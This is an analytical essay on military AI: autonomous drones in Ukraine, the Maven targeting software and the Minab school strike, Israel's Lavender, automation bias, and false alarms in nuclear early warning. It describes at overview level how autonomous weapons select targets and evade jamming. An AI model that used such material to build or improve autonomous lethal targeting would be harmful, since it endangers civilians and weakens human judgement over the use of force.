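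Small additions can turn a last-mile drone into an AWS. The Fourth Law plans to add automatic bomb release, target recognition, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that with bomb release and target recognition on board, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then attack whatever matched its target profile near that point. Its airframe and basic module might be the same. ZIR's makers told CSIS that their system could accept a mission to find and destroy targets within a zone without radio contact.

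CSIS, whose account runs to the end of 2024, concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. Later reports suggest that a few fully autonomous weapons have reached it since. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose its own targets with no radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. Ukrainian analysts found hardware for the same purpose in Russia's V2U drone. In a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, operators chose the target area and software picked the aim point. McAuliffe is cautious about an older claim that autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, because other reports say that the drones were preprogrammed, and a drone that flies to stored coordinates and explodes does not select its target.

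Helsing's Centaur, the software that flew a Gripen fighter in a test, has more autonomy than any of these weapons in flight but less in targeting. Manoeuvring a fighter against a piloted opponent is far more complex than homing on a radar, but it is separate from targeting, so it doesn't by itself make the Gripen an AWS. Lundgren and Wood therefore recommend describing which functions are autonomous rather than calling a whole vehicle autonomous.

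### How recognition fails

A recognition model can stop working when the conditions of a war change. Early in the 2022 invasion, the Avengers team trained its software on footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads used by Russian columns. The models became less useful after Russian forces withdrew from the north, because the new footage came from drones and showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions. These models supported analysts and did not steer weapons, so people could notice the problem and retrain them. A missile with the same weakness would apply its outdated model to any object it encountered.

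Weather, darkness and dense city streets also degrade the sensor data. Enemies use camouflage and decoys, such as inflatable tanks and false gun positions. CSIS reports that AI-powered software counters decoys that fool the human eye, but also that decoys are among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition. It gives no test figures for either claim. Each claim could be true for a time, because engineers retrain their models on new footage and the enemy then changes the decoys. Frequent retraining also means that the model on the front line may no longer be the one that reviewers tested.

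Many failures start elsewhere in the system. In 2012, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reported that the first version of the American directive listed human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications and cyberattack among the possible causes. The ICRC adds spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukraine's own jammers frequently disrupt its drones.

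These errors are more dangerous on a weapon than in a command post because there are fewer chances to correct them. According to the ICRC, a person supervises almost all existing AWS in real time and can intervene, many of the weapons stay in one place, and most operate where there are no civilians. If a drone continues its attack while its communications are jammed, no one can supervise it or intervene. The drone may still abort by itself, but only for reasons that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect.

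### Field results

The best-known performance figures come from CSIS, which reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets in about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones without it. It also reports that autonomous navigation reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the success rates in interviews, but the companies sell the equipment, and no independent tester appears to have checked the rates.

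CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, but a rise in the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent is an increase of three and a half to eight times. Highly skilled pilots reach 30–50 per cent without the new software, so for them the gain may be less than double. The saving in drones may not be separate evidence, because a higher success rate would itself reduce the number needed. An attacker needs eight drones on average if one attempt in eight succeeds, and fewer than two if three in four succeed.

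A "success" may also disable a tank without destroying it, because Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the chosen point. The rate measures how often a drone reaches the target its pilot picked. It does not show how often software would pick the right target by itself, and CSIS gives no field figure for that. It is unclear whether commanders gave the new modules to better crews or sent them against easier targets, either of which would inflate the difference.

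McAuliffe finds no reliable estimate of how many such drones are on the battlefield today, only indications that they are a small share of the millions that both sides have deployed. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

### The case for onboard autonomy

Jamming is the strongest practical reason for onboard autonomy in Ukraine. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on to its target from a kilometre away can cross this zone without a radio link. Hills and buildings also block the signal, especially when a drone descends towards its target.

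Delay is another reason for onboard autonomy. The video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late, during which a vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. Onboard software reacts to the live camera image. It also does most of the flying, so soldiers can learn to use an autonomous mode in half an hour to a day, which an army short of people values highly.

Onboard navigation also extends drones' reach. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a zone of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, and some find their way by comparing camera images with stored maps. But the Lyutyi drone, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of the successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, mostly relies on an operator for its final approach.

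These arguments mainly support autonomy in flying and steering after a person has chosen the target. Letting the machine choose the target needs a further justification, such as a target that appears only after the link has gone, or an attack too fast for people to answer, as when ships defend against incoming missiles. According to a report carried by NDTV, the April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine makes a broader claim, that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but adds that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Speed is a much weaker reason to let a machine choose the target when the target is a parked truck than when it is a missile seconds from impact.

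Onboard guidance might also spare civilians, since a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead and miss less often. ZIR's makers put its accuracy at roughly 90 centimetres. But accuracy reduces harm only if the target is the right one, and an accurate strike on a family's van would still harm civilians.

### The case against unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapon systems: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people.

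The ICRC bases its argument about unpredictable weapons on the rule that an attacker must aim at a specific military objective. A commander who can't tell what will trigger a weapon can't aim it at one. The ICRC is especially worried about opaque machine-learning systems, and most of all about those that continue to learn after an attack has begun. A defender of such weapons could answer that tests can establish a model's error rate even if nobody can explain a particular output. The dispute would then be about whether a known error rate is enough to satisfy the law. The defender's answer is more plausible if the tests resemble the battlefield, but the Avengers team's experience suggests that this resemblance may not last long.

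Even an autonomous weapon whose workings are understood may fail to recognise people whom the law protects. The law protects surrendering soldiers, but a sensor may not be able to tell them from soldiers who are still fighting. It also protects the wounded, who may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. A civilian's protection can depend on motive, which no target profile can encode. Someone who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses protection for a time, but someone who steals them for money does not.

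Artillery also kills soldiers who are about to surrender, but the ICRC justifies a higher standard for an AWS by the judgement its user has to make. A gunner applies force to a chosen target at a chosen time and place and can judge the situation there, whereas the user of an AWS has to judge in advance the status of people who have not yet appeared. This argument is somewhat weaker when the gunner shells an unseen position many kilometres away, but even then the shell lands within a minute or so, while a loitering weapon may search for hours.

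The ICRC says that armed forces now generally use AWS only against objects, and that a ban on anti-personnel AWS would work best if adopted before such weapons exist. There may be little time left, since ZIR's software already recognises infantry as a class of target. This alone does not make ZIR an anti-personnel AWS, but a developer who wanted to build one would already have that component. Even with the ban, many people would remain exposed to lethal attack, because a weapon that recognises tanks kills their crews. The ICRC proposes to restrict what can trigger an attack, because a tank's military status is far less likely to change than a person's.

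The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons used against objects to target only those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A utility truck is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a similar truck may be carrying families away from the front. This limit could considerably hinder an army whose enemy moves troops in ordinary vans, because human operators would have to find and choose each van, and jamming may prevent that.

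## Decision support in command and targeting

Picking out a van full of soldiers from ordinary traffic takes many analysts and hours of footage, and armed forces increasingly use decision-support software for part of that work. The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which started in 2017 to try to sort through drone footage by computer. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number of users doubles every six months. At that rate, it would be about 80,000 a year later.

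### From the sensor to the officer's screen

An AI-DSS can describe, predict or recommend, and Maven does all three. Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a wood. Going by CSIS's account, the launcher would reach an officer in about five steps:

1. **Fusion.** Maven puts the drone's video on the same map as satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
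2. **Detection.** A computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video and marks it with a yellow box. This is a description, which an analyst can confirm or reject.
3. **Patterns over time.** A language model can go through thousands of earlier detections. It might find that launchers tend to leave this wood at dusk, which helps to predict where this one will be.
4. **Ranking.** The software recommends a response by listing the aircraft and batteries that could hit the launcher and ranking them. The Pentagon's demonstrations compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The system can also rank targets by strategic importance, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
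5. **Decision.** The officer picks a target and a weapon, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds.

Each step uses the output of the one before. If the model mistakes a grain lorry for a launcher and the analyst lets the label stand, the later steps will rank the lorry as a target and match it to an aircraft that can strike it. The officer then sees the ranked target and the matched aircraft, perhaps with no sign that the label was doubtful. Displaying the model's confidence score would not reliably help. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, warn that classifiers can report wrong labels with high confidence.

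Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The models have probably improved since then, but the figures are still a good reason to keep an analyst at the detection step, who can check the yellow box against the picture inside it. They are a weaker reason to rely on the officer at the last step, who may be looking mainly at a list.

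### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the source of the most quoted figure about Maven, developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers and software engineers practise finding targets, removing unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. A general from the corps, quoted by MeriTalk (2024), said the aim at first was simply to identify potential targets with AI and pass them digitally to "a shooter".

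*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors over eight months and watched one development exercise.

The result is impressive, but it measures how much work a staff can get through, not whether they would notice that a building mapped as a barracks is now a school. Practice targets don't include such cases. Because the Army was using the system in operations, Probasco did not publish its details, so outsiders can't check which aspects of performance the two cells matched on. Later accounts date the result to 2022 or to 2023–24, but they draw on the same research, so they don't confirm it independently.

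Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Frank Whitworth, then head of the Pentagon's agency for satellite imagery and mapping, later said that Maven could make 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Nobody has shown that 20 people can judge recommendations that quickly.

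### Maven in the Iran war

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Officials have said on the record that AI helped to run it but have said little about how well it worked. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools helped his staff sift data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on "what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he named no system. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference how Maven takes a user from identifying a target to attacking it. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

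Press reports give more detail but rely largely on unnamed sources. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) cites The Washington Post's report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The article also says that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's report that Claude's uses included intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

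The number of strikes is better established than the software's part in them. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But that number also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within reach and how long planners had prepared, so it can't be attributed to the software alone.

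Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about the distinction between onboard autonomy and decision support. The company refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A restriction on autonomous weapons would not cover Claude's reported work in Maven as long as a person approves each target.

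### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper said in May that the Pentagon's investigation was "coming to an end". As of 23 October, the Pentagon had still not published it, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The account below therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

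The site had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a wall had separated it from the base by 2016. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes what happened next:

- By 2019 an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, which still listed a military facility.
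- Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, so staff had to assess more than 1,000 possible targets in a matter of days.
- Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military remained high throughout.
- CENTCOM had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

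In CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the account that a chain of reviewers had no reason for doubt. The two accounts could both be true if the warnings were attached to so many targets that people stopped noticing them, or if only the senior commanders saw them.

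Sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. Early reports blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials, and other officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg later reported that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called Bloomberg's report "wrong" and said human error was the likely cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*.

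These positions conflict less than they seem to. Software can work as designed and still rank targets from a false record, and a person did fail to update the record. But if staff thought Maven was checking the intelligence, and Palantir never intended it to, then nobody was checking it.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's systems raised similar questions two years earlier. Most of the public figures concern Lavender, the program that marks people, and come from one investigation, Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, April 2024). The investigation relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims.

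According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with the people in its dataset. A high score made someone a potential target. The dataset also included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If the developers labelled these workers as militants, the software would learn to give high scores to people who live and communicate as they do, so its errors would repeatedly affect the same kind of person.

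The list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the officers put the error rate at about 10 per cent, which implies that about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The 10 per cent makes sense only as a share of the list, because Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, and wrongly flagging a tenth of those who were not militants would have put some 200,000 people on it.

The figure of 3,700 is approximate and depends on what the officers counted as an error. The extract in Longreads (2024) mentions people with only a loose connection to militant groups, whom others might classify differently. The error rate also doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed. Nor is the figure a count of deaths, because the army may not have attacked everyone on the list, and its strikes could kill others. According to The Conversation, "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerted the military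 when people on the list went home, often to their families. An attack there could kill relatives whether or not Lavender was right about the target.

One officer said that the human check took about 20 seconds per person and that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". At that pace, one officer could review the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was male, so it could catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a man.

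The Israeli military says that the software's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* reports that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military and its critics may well agree that a person authorised each strike, but they disagree about how much that person checked. Records of review times and refusals would help settle this. The same issue arises with Gospel, which a former officer quoted by +972 called "a mass assassination factory" that produces targets almost automatically.

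### Automation bias and the experiments

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that automation bias, or accepting a machine's output unchecked, can persist even when other evidence contradicts the machine. This bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as Bloomberg's sources describe at CENTCOM. The second mistake is harder to notice because there is no output to question.

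Algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines which tendency prevails in national security decisions and how this varies with knowledge of AI. Its experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries chosen to differ in the size of their AI industries. Participants carried out an identification task, some with advice attributed to a human and some with advice attributed to an AI. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was, and registered their predictions in advance.

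Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could do harm by moving officers from mild distrust to too much trust. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants' knowledge of AI came from before the study, and people who have learned about AI may differ from others in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, with no commander waiting for an answer and no lives at stake.

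A study at West Point, the US Army's academy, examined cadets, who more closely resemble the people who will use these systems. According to Defense One (2026), Horowitz said the study suggests that training can reduce automation bias in military personnel, but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets also haven't worked in a targeting cell under wartime pressure, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last there.

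In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences. They found that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and recommend changes in system design and organisation as well as training. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a form of the bias specific to software like Maven. Because the software combines so many sources, officers may assume it has already cross-checked them and stop cross-checking them themselves.

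### Is advice safer because a person decides?

Many people consider decision support safer than an autonomous weapon because a person can catch the machine's errors before anyone fires. This assumes that the person has time to check, information from outside the system, and the authority to refuse. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute and little outside information. The argument should apply much better to planned strikes, since a staff can spend days on a target and consult other sources.

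#### Time

Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, commanders could choose to have the same staff examine each target for about 33 times as long, or examine about 33 times as many targets for no longer than before.

In the cases on record, militaries seem to have used the saved time to choose more targets. The Army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour, so it does not intend to use the saved time to question them. Sankar said that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, or 4,000 working hours at 40 hours a week. Much of that time no doubt went on copying data between systems. But the other 49 people also looked at the evidence, and one of them might have noticed the playground in Minab.

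#### Independent information

Several reviewers offer much better protection than one only if they work from separate evidence. Suppose each of five reviewers would notice a wrongly classified site half the time. If their chances of noticing are independent, the mistake gets past all five about 3 times in 100. If all five read the same database entry and trust it, the mistake can get past them nearly 50 times in 100. In Minab, the reviewers apparently relied on the same wrong classification. The analyst's note would have been independent evidence, but it was in another system.

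Fusion worsens this problem by making it harder for an officer who sees a single map to tell whether three symbols come from three sensors or from one report copied into three databases. But fusion can also help. A system with access to all the sources could have placed the analyst's note beside the target, which no overworked officer had time to do by hand. Whitworth's agency has introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. Readers can learn from it how a product was made, but not whether the evidence behind it is independent.

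#### Authority to refuse

The officers reviewing Lavender's list could presumably have rejected a name. But according to +972, the army had given sweeping approval for officers to adopt the list, and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. In Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the databases contained a warning, and the people with the most authority to stop and check decided to go ahead.

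A separate civilian-protection team can help, because its members aren't accountable for the number of targets struck. Congress created a Pentagon office for this purpose, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it back sharply, according to Michigan Public (2026). One person could hardly have examined 1,000 targets in a few days, even if commanders had asked about each one.

#### What remains of the argument

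A human check can still be useful despite these failures. In Maven's own tests, analysts were better than the software at recognising objects, and a person can notice things the software wasn't designed to detect. Its successes are also harder to see than its failures, because a strike that an officer cancelled rarely makes the news.

Mistakes of this kind predate AI decision support. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that an American aircraft mistakenly attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. An outdated database could have led to the strike on Minab even without AI. A defender of Maven can fairly ask how many mistakes were made per 1,000 targets before and after its introduction, but nobody has published reliable figures for either period. Even if the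 rate fell, the number of mistakes could rise if forces struck more targets. At a rate of one mistake per 1,000 targets, 13 of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in 38 days would have been wrong.

The argument that advice is safer therefore holds only under certain conditions, such as when an analyst can compare a label with a clear image and has time to reject it. A person giving the final order is not enough for the argument to apply to an AI-DSS. A commander can quickly change these conditions without changing the software, for example by doubling the day's target list, which leaves less time to check each target.

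### The claimed benefits and the evidence for them

Speed and reduced staffing needs are the best-supported benefits, although the main figures come from exercises and from Maven's users and maker. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates.

A second claim is that software lets commanders consider more options. The law requires them to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, so a longer list could help them find a smaller bomb or a safer time of day. Whether it does depends on how the software ranks the options. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the criteria are operational, such as time, distance and fuel. CSIS says that Maven also shows information about civilian populations, but does not say whether this affects the ranking. If it doesn't, the least harmful option may be far down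 the list, where a hurried officer could miss it.

The third claim is that AI can improve estimates of civilian harm and catch mistakes before a strike. This is plausible, since comparing old records with new images is tedious work that suits a machine. After Minab, Palantir built tools to do something similar. According to Bloomberg's source, they look for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested them. They could also reinforce the expectation that software will catch any error, an expectation that reportedly misled CENTCOM's staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could either reduce or increase civilian harm, depending largely on how well leaders implement it and how well humans oversee it.

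The few field figures available don't show how Maven affected civilian harm. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, lists 64 strikes there attributed to American forces in the two years before that and 153 in the two years after. The civilian deaths it documented rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone, 2026), a newsletter critical of Palantir, cites these figures but also lists other changes in the same period, including looser targeting rules and strike approval at lower levels of command, any of which could explain the rise.

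Better evidence would require the military to record when AI contributed to a strike, which it may not always do. After an American strike on 2 February 2024, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused an error. A CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the command could not determine whether anyone had used it.

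## Decision support in early warning and nuclear command

A targeting staff can usually postpone a strike to check a doubtful target, but officers watching for a nuclear attack have little time to check a warning. The missiles would arrive within about half an hour, or sooner if a submarine fired them. These officers have relied on computers to monitor the sky since long before machine learning. If a short deadline can make advice as dangerous as action, this is likely to happen in nuclear early warning.

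### The warning chain

The American system of 1980 is unusually well documented, because false alarms led the Senate to investigate it. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, describe a chain with roughly five steps:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch and compare it with recordings of earlier Soviet launches.
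2. Radars on the ground pick up the missile itself some minutes later.
3. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analyse the data and send the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's, its backup, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.
4. Officers at the four posts confer. Duty officers hold the first conference, a second brings in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a third brings in the president.
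5. The president decides whether to retaliate.

In the last step, the president may have only three to seven minutes to decide. That estimate comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

AI could be used in any of the first four steps. A classifier could separate missile plumes from other sources of heat, and other software could combine satellite and radar tracks, predict where a missile will land, or summarise the evidence for the conference. These uses are all decision support. Software would have authority to launch only if its output could release weapons without a person's decision.

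The known design that came closest to automatic nuclear launch is Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) lists conditions for its use, including a preliminary command from the leadership, confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the General Staff. A reserve command post could then order a launch. Soviet officials discussed making that order automatic, but documents from the time show that the idea had too little support, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way.

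Software that recommends a response comes between warning and launch. Hart and Goldwater wanted the military to keep the task of judging whether an attack is under way separate from that of managing the response. They admitted that this was an intuition that had received little formal study, but everyone they asked agreed with it. A program that ranked retaliatory options on the same screen as the warning, much as Maven ranks strikes beside its detections, would weaken that separation even if it were not connected to a missile.

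### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on a given day, that the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, one real one. The exact calculation is:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099

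An alarm is therefore real about 1 per cent of the time. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.989% |
| The system detects every attack | 0.990% |
| False alarms fall to one day in 100,000 | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor with the same error rates must agree | 99% |
| The second sensor repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 50% |
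| The chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 in a crisis | 91% |

Better detection hardly helps because it only catches the one attack in 1,000 that the system used to miss, and the 100 false alarms remain. A second sensor removes nearly all the false alarms, provided it fails for different reasons than the first. The American system paired infrared satellites with radar because a bright cloud may look like a rocket motor in infrared but not on radar. Waiting for both sensors to confirm an attack roughly doubles the share of missed attacks, to 0.2 per cent, and delays the warning by minutes because radar detects the missile later.

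Radars make mistakes too. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Even two accurate sensors cannot establish whether a real launch is harmless. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. Odom (1980) reported to the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The detection was correct, but officers still had to judge whether the launch was a threat.

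The real system gave false alarms much more often than the one in the example. In the 18 months to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America, or about one every four days. Four alarms, all false, reached the second level, and none reached the third. At that rate, and with the same invented chance of attack, about one in 7,000 second-level alarms would be real. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack on a given day, but it surely rises in a crisis, and the last row of the table shows that the same alarm is then far more likely to be real. Much of the evidence for judging an alarm is therefore political, and warning sensors don't measure it.

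### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a test put a simulated attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's live warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, describes the response. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, and began the alert procedure. But officers at SAC and the Pentagon compared the display with data they received directly from the sensors that were supposed to feed it, and within a minute they noticed that the data didn't fit a mass attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. A second-level conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

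Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown was writing much sooner after the event, though he also had a reason to reassure the president. Sources also disagree on which alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who according to Gates was a minute from calling the president. The National Security Archive dates that alarm to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

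The June alarm began on the 3rd at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then a rapidly growing number. SAC had its bomber crews start their engines. NORAD's own screen showed no missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip was writing the digit 2 at random into messages that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

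The sensor indicators beside the computer's figures showed no launches, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The figures also differed between command posts and didn't follow any pattern that an attack would produce. The Pentagon's duty officer called a second-level conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference had its own checklist, so Pacific Command's airborne command post took off anyway.

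NORAD then changed its software to catch the error. The change failed when the error returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD later gave the test messages a different format and added a display of outgoing messages. SAC also told its duty officer to compare both data feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to judge because the error came from the satellite system itself. Its algorithm reported one missile launched from the United States, then several more, and the system automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) attributes the error to sunlight reflected off high clouds. The designers had been particularly proud of leaving the assessment to computers, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces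 Project (2022), Podvig's research site.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and his crew tested the equipment and found no fault. They then looked at the picture from the satellites' sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and that the system was new and unreliable. He reported the alarm as false. In an Associated Press interview that the Los Angeles Times republished, he cited the lack of radar confirmation as one reason and said he had been "only 50/50". The lack of a radar signal was weak evidence in the first minutes, because radar would detect a real missile only well after launch.

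The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says that Petrov decided not to report the apparent launches to his superiors. Podvig writes that they already had the alarm, and that Petrov's contribution was to tell them it was wrong. Podvig also doubts that Petrov prevented a war. Soviet plans called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so the General Staff would at most have issued the preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig warns, however, that hardly any documents about Soviet accidents are available and that the record rests mostly on memoirs and interviews.

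### What survival can show

People recognised the false alarm each time. But three successes in three trials are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. Even if officers judged all 147 possible threats correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 2 per cent, or about two errors a year. Such an error need not have led to war, because it would have had to go undetected in two more conferences. The calculation also treats the cases as independent and equally difficult, which they were not. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors clearly contradicted the display, and nobody has had to reject an alarm shown by both satellites and radar when the two countries were close to war.

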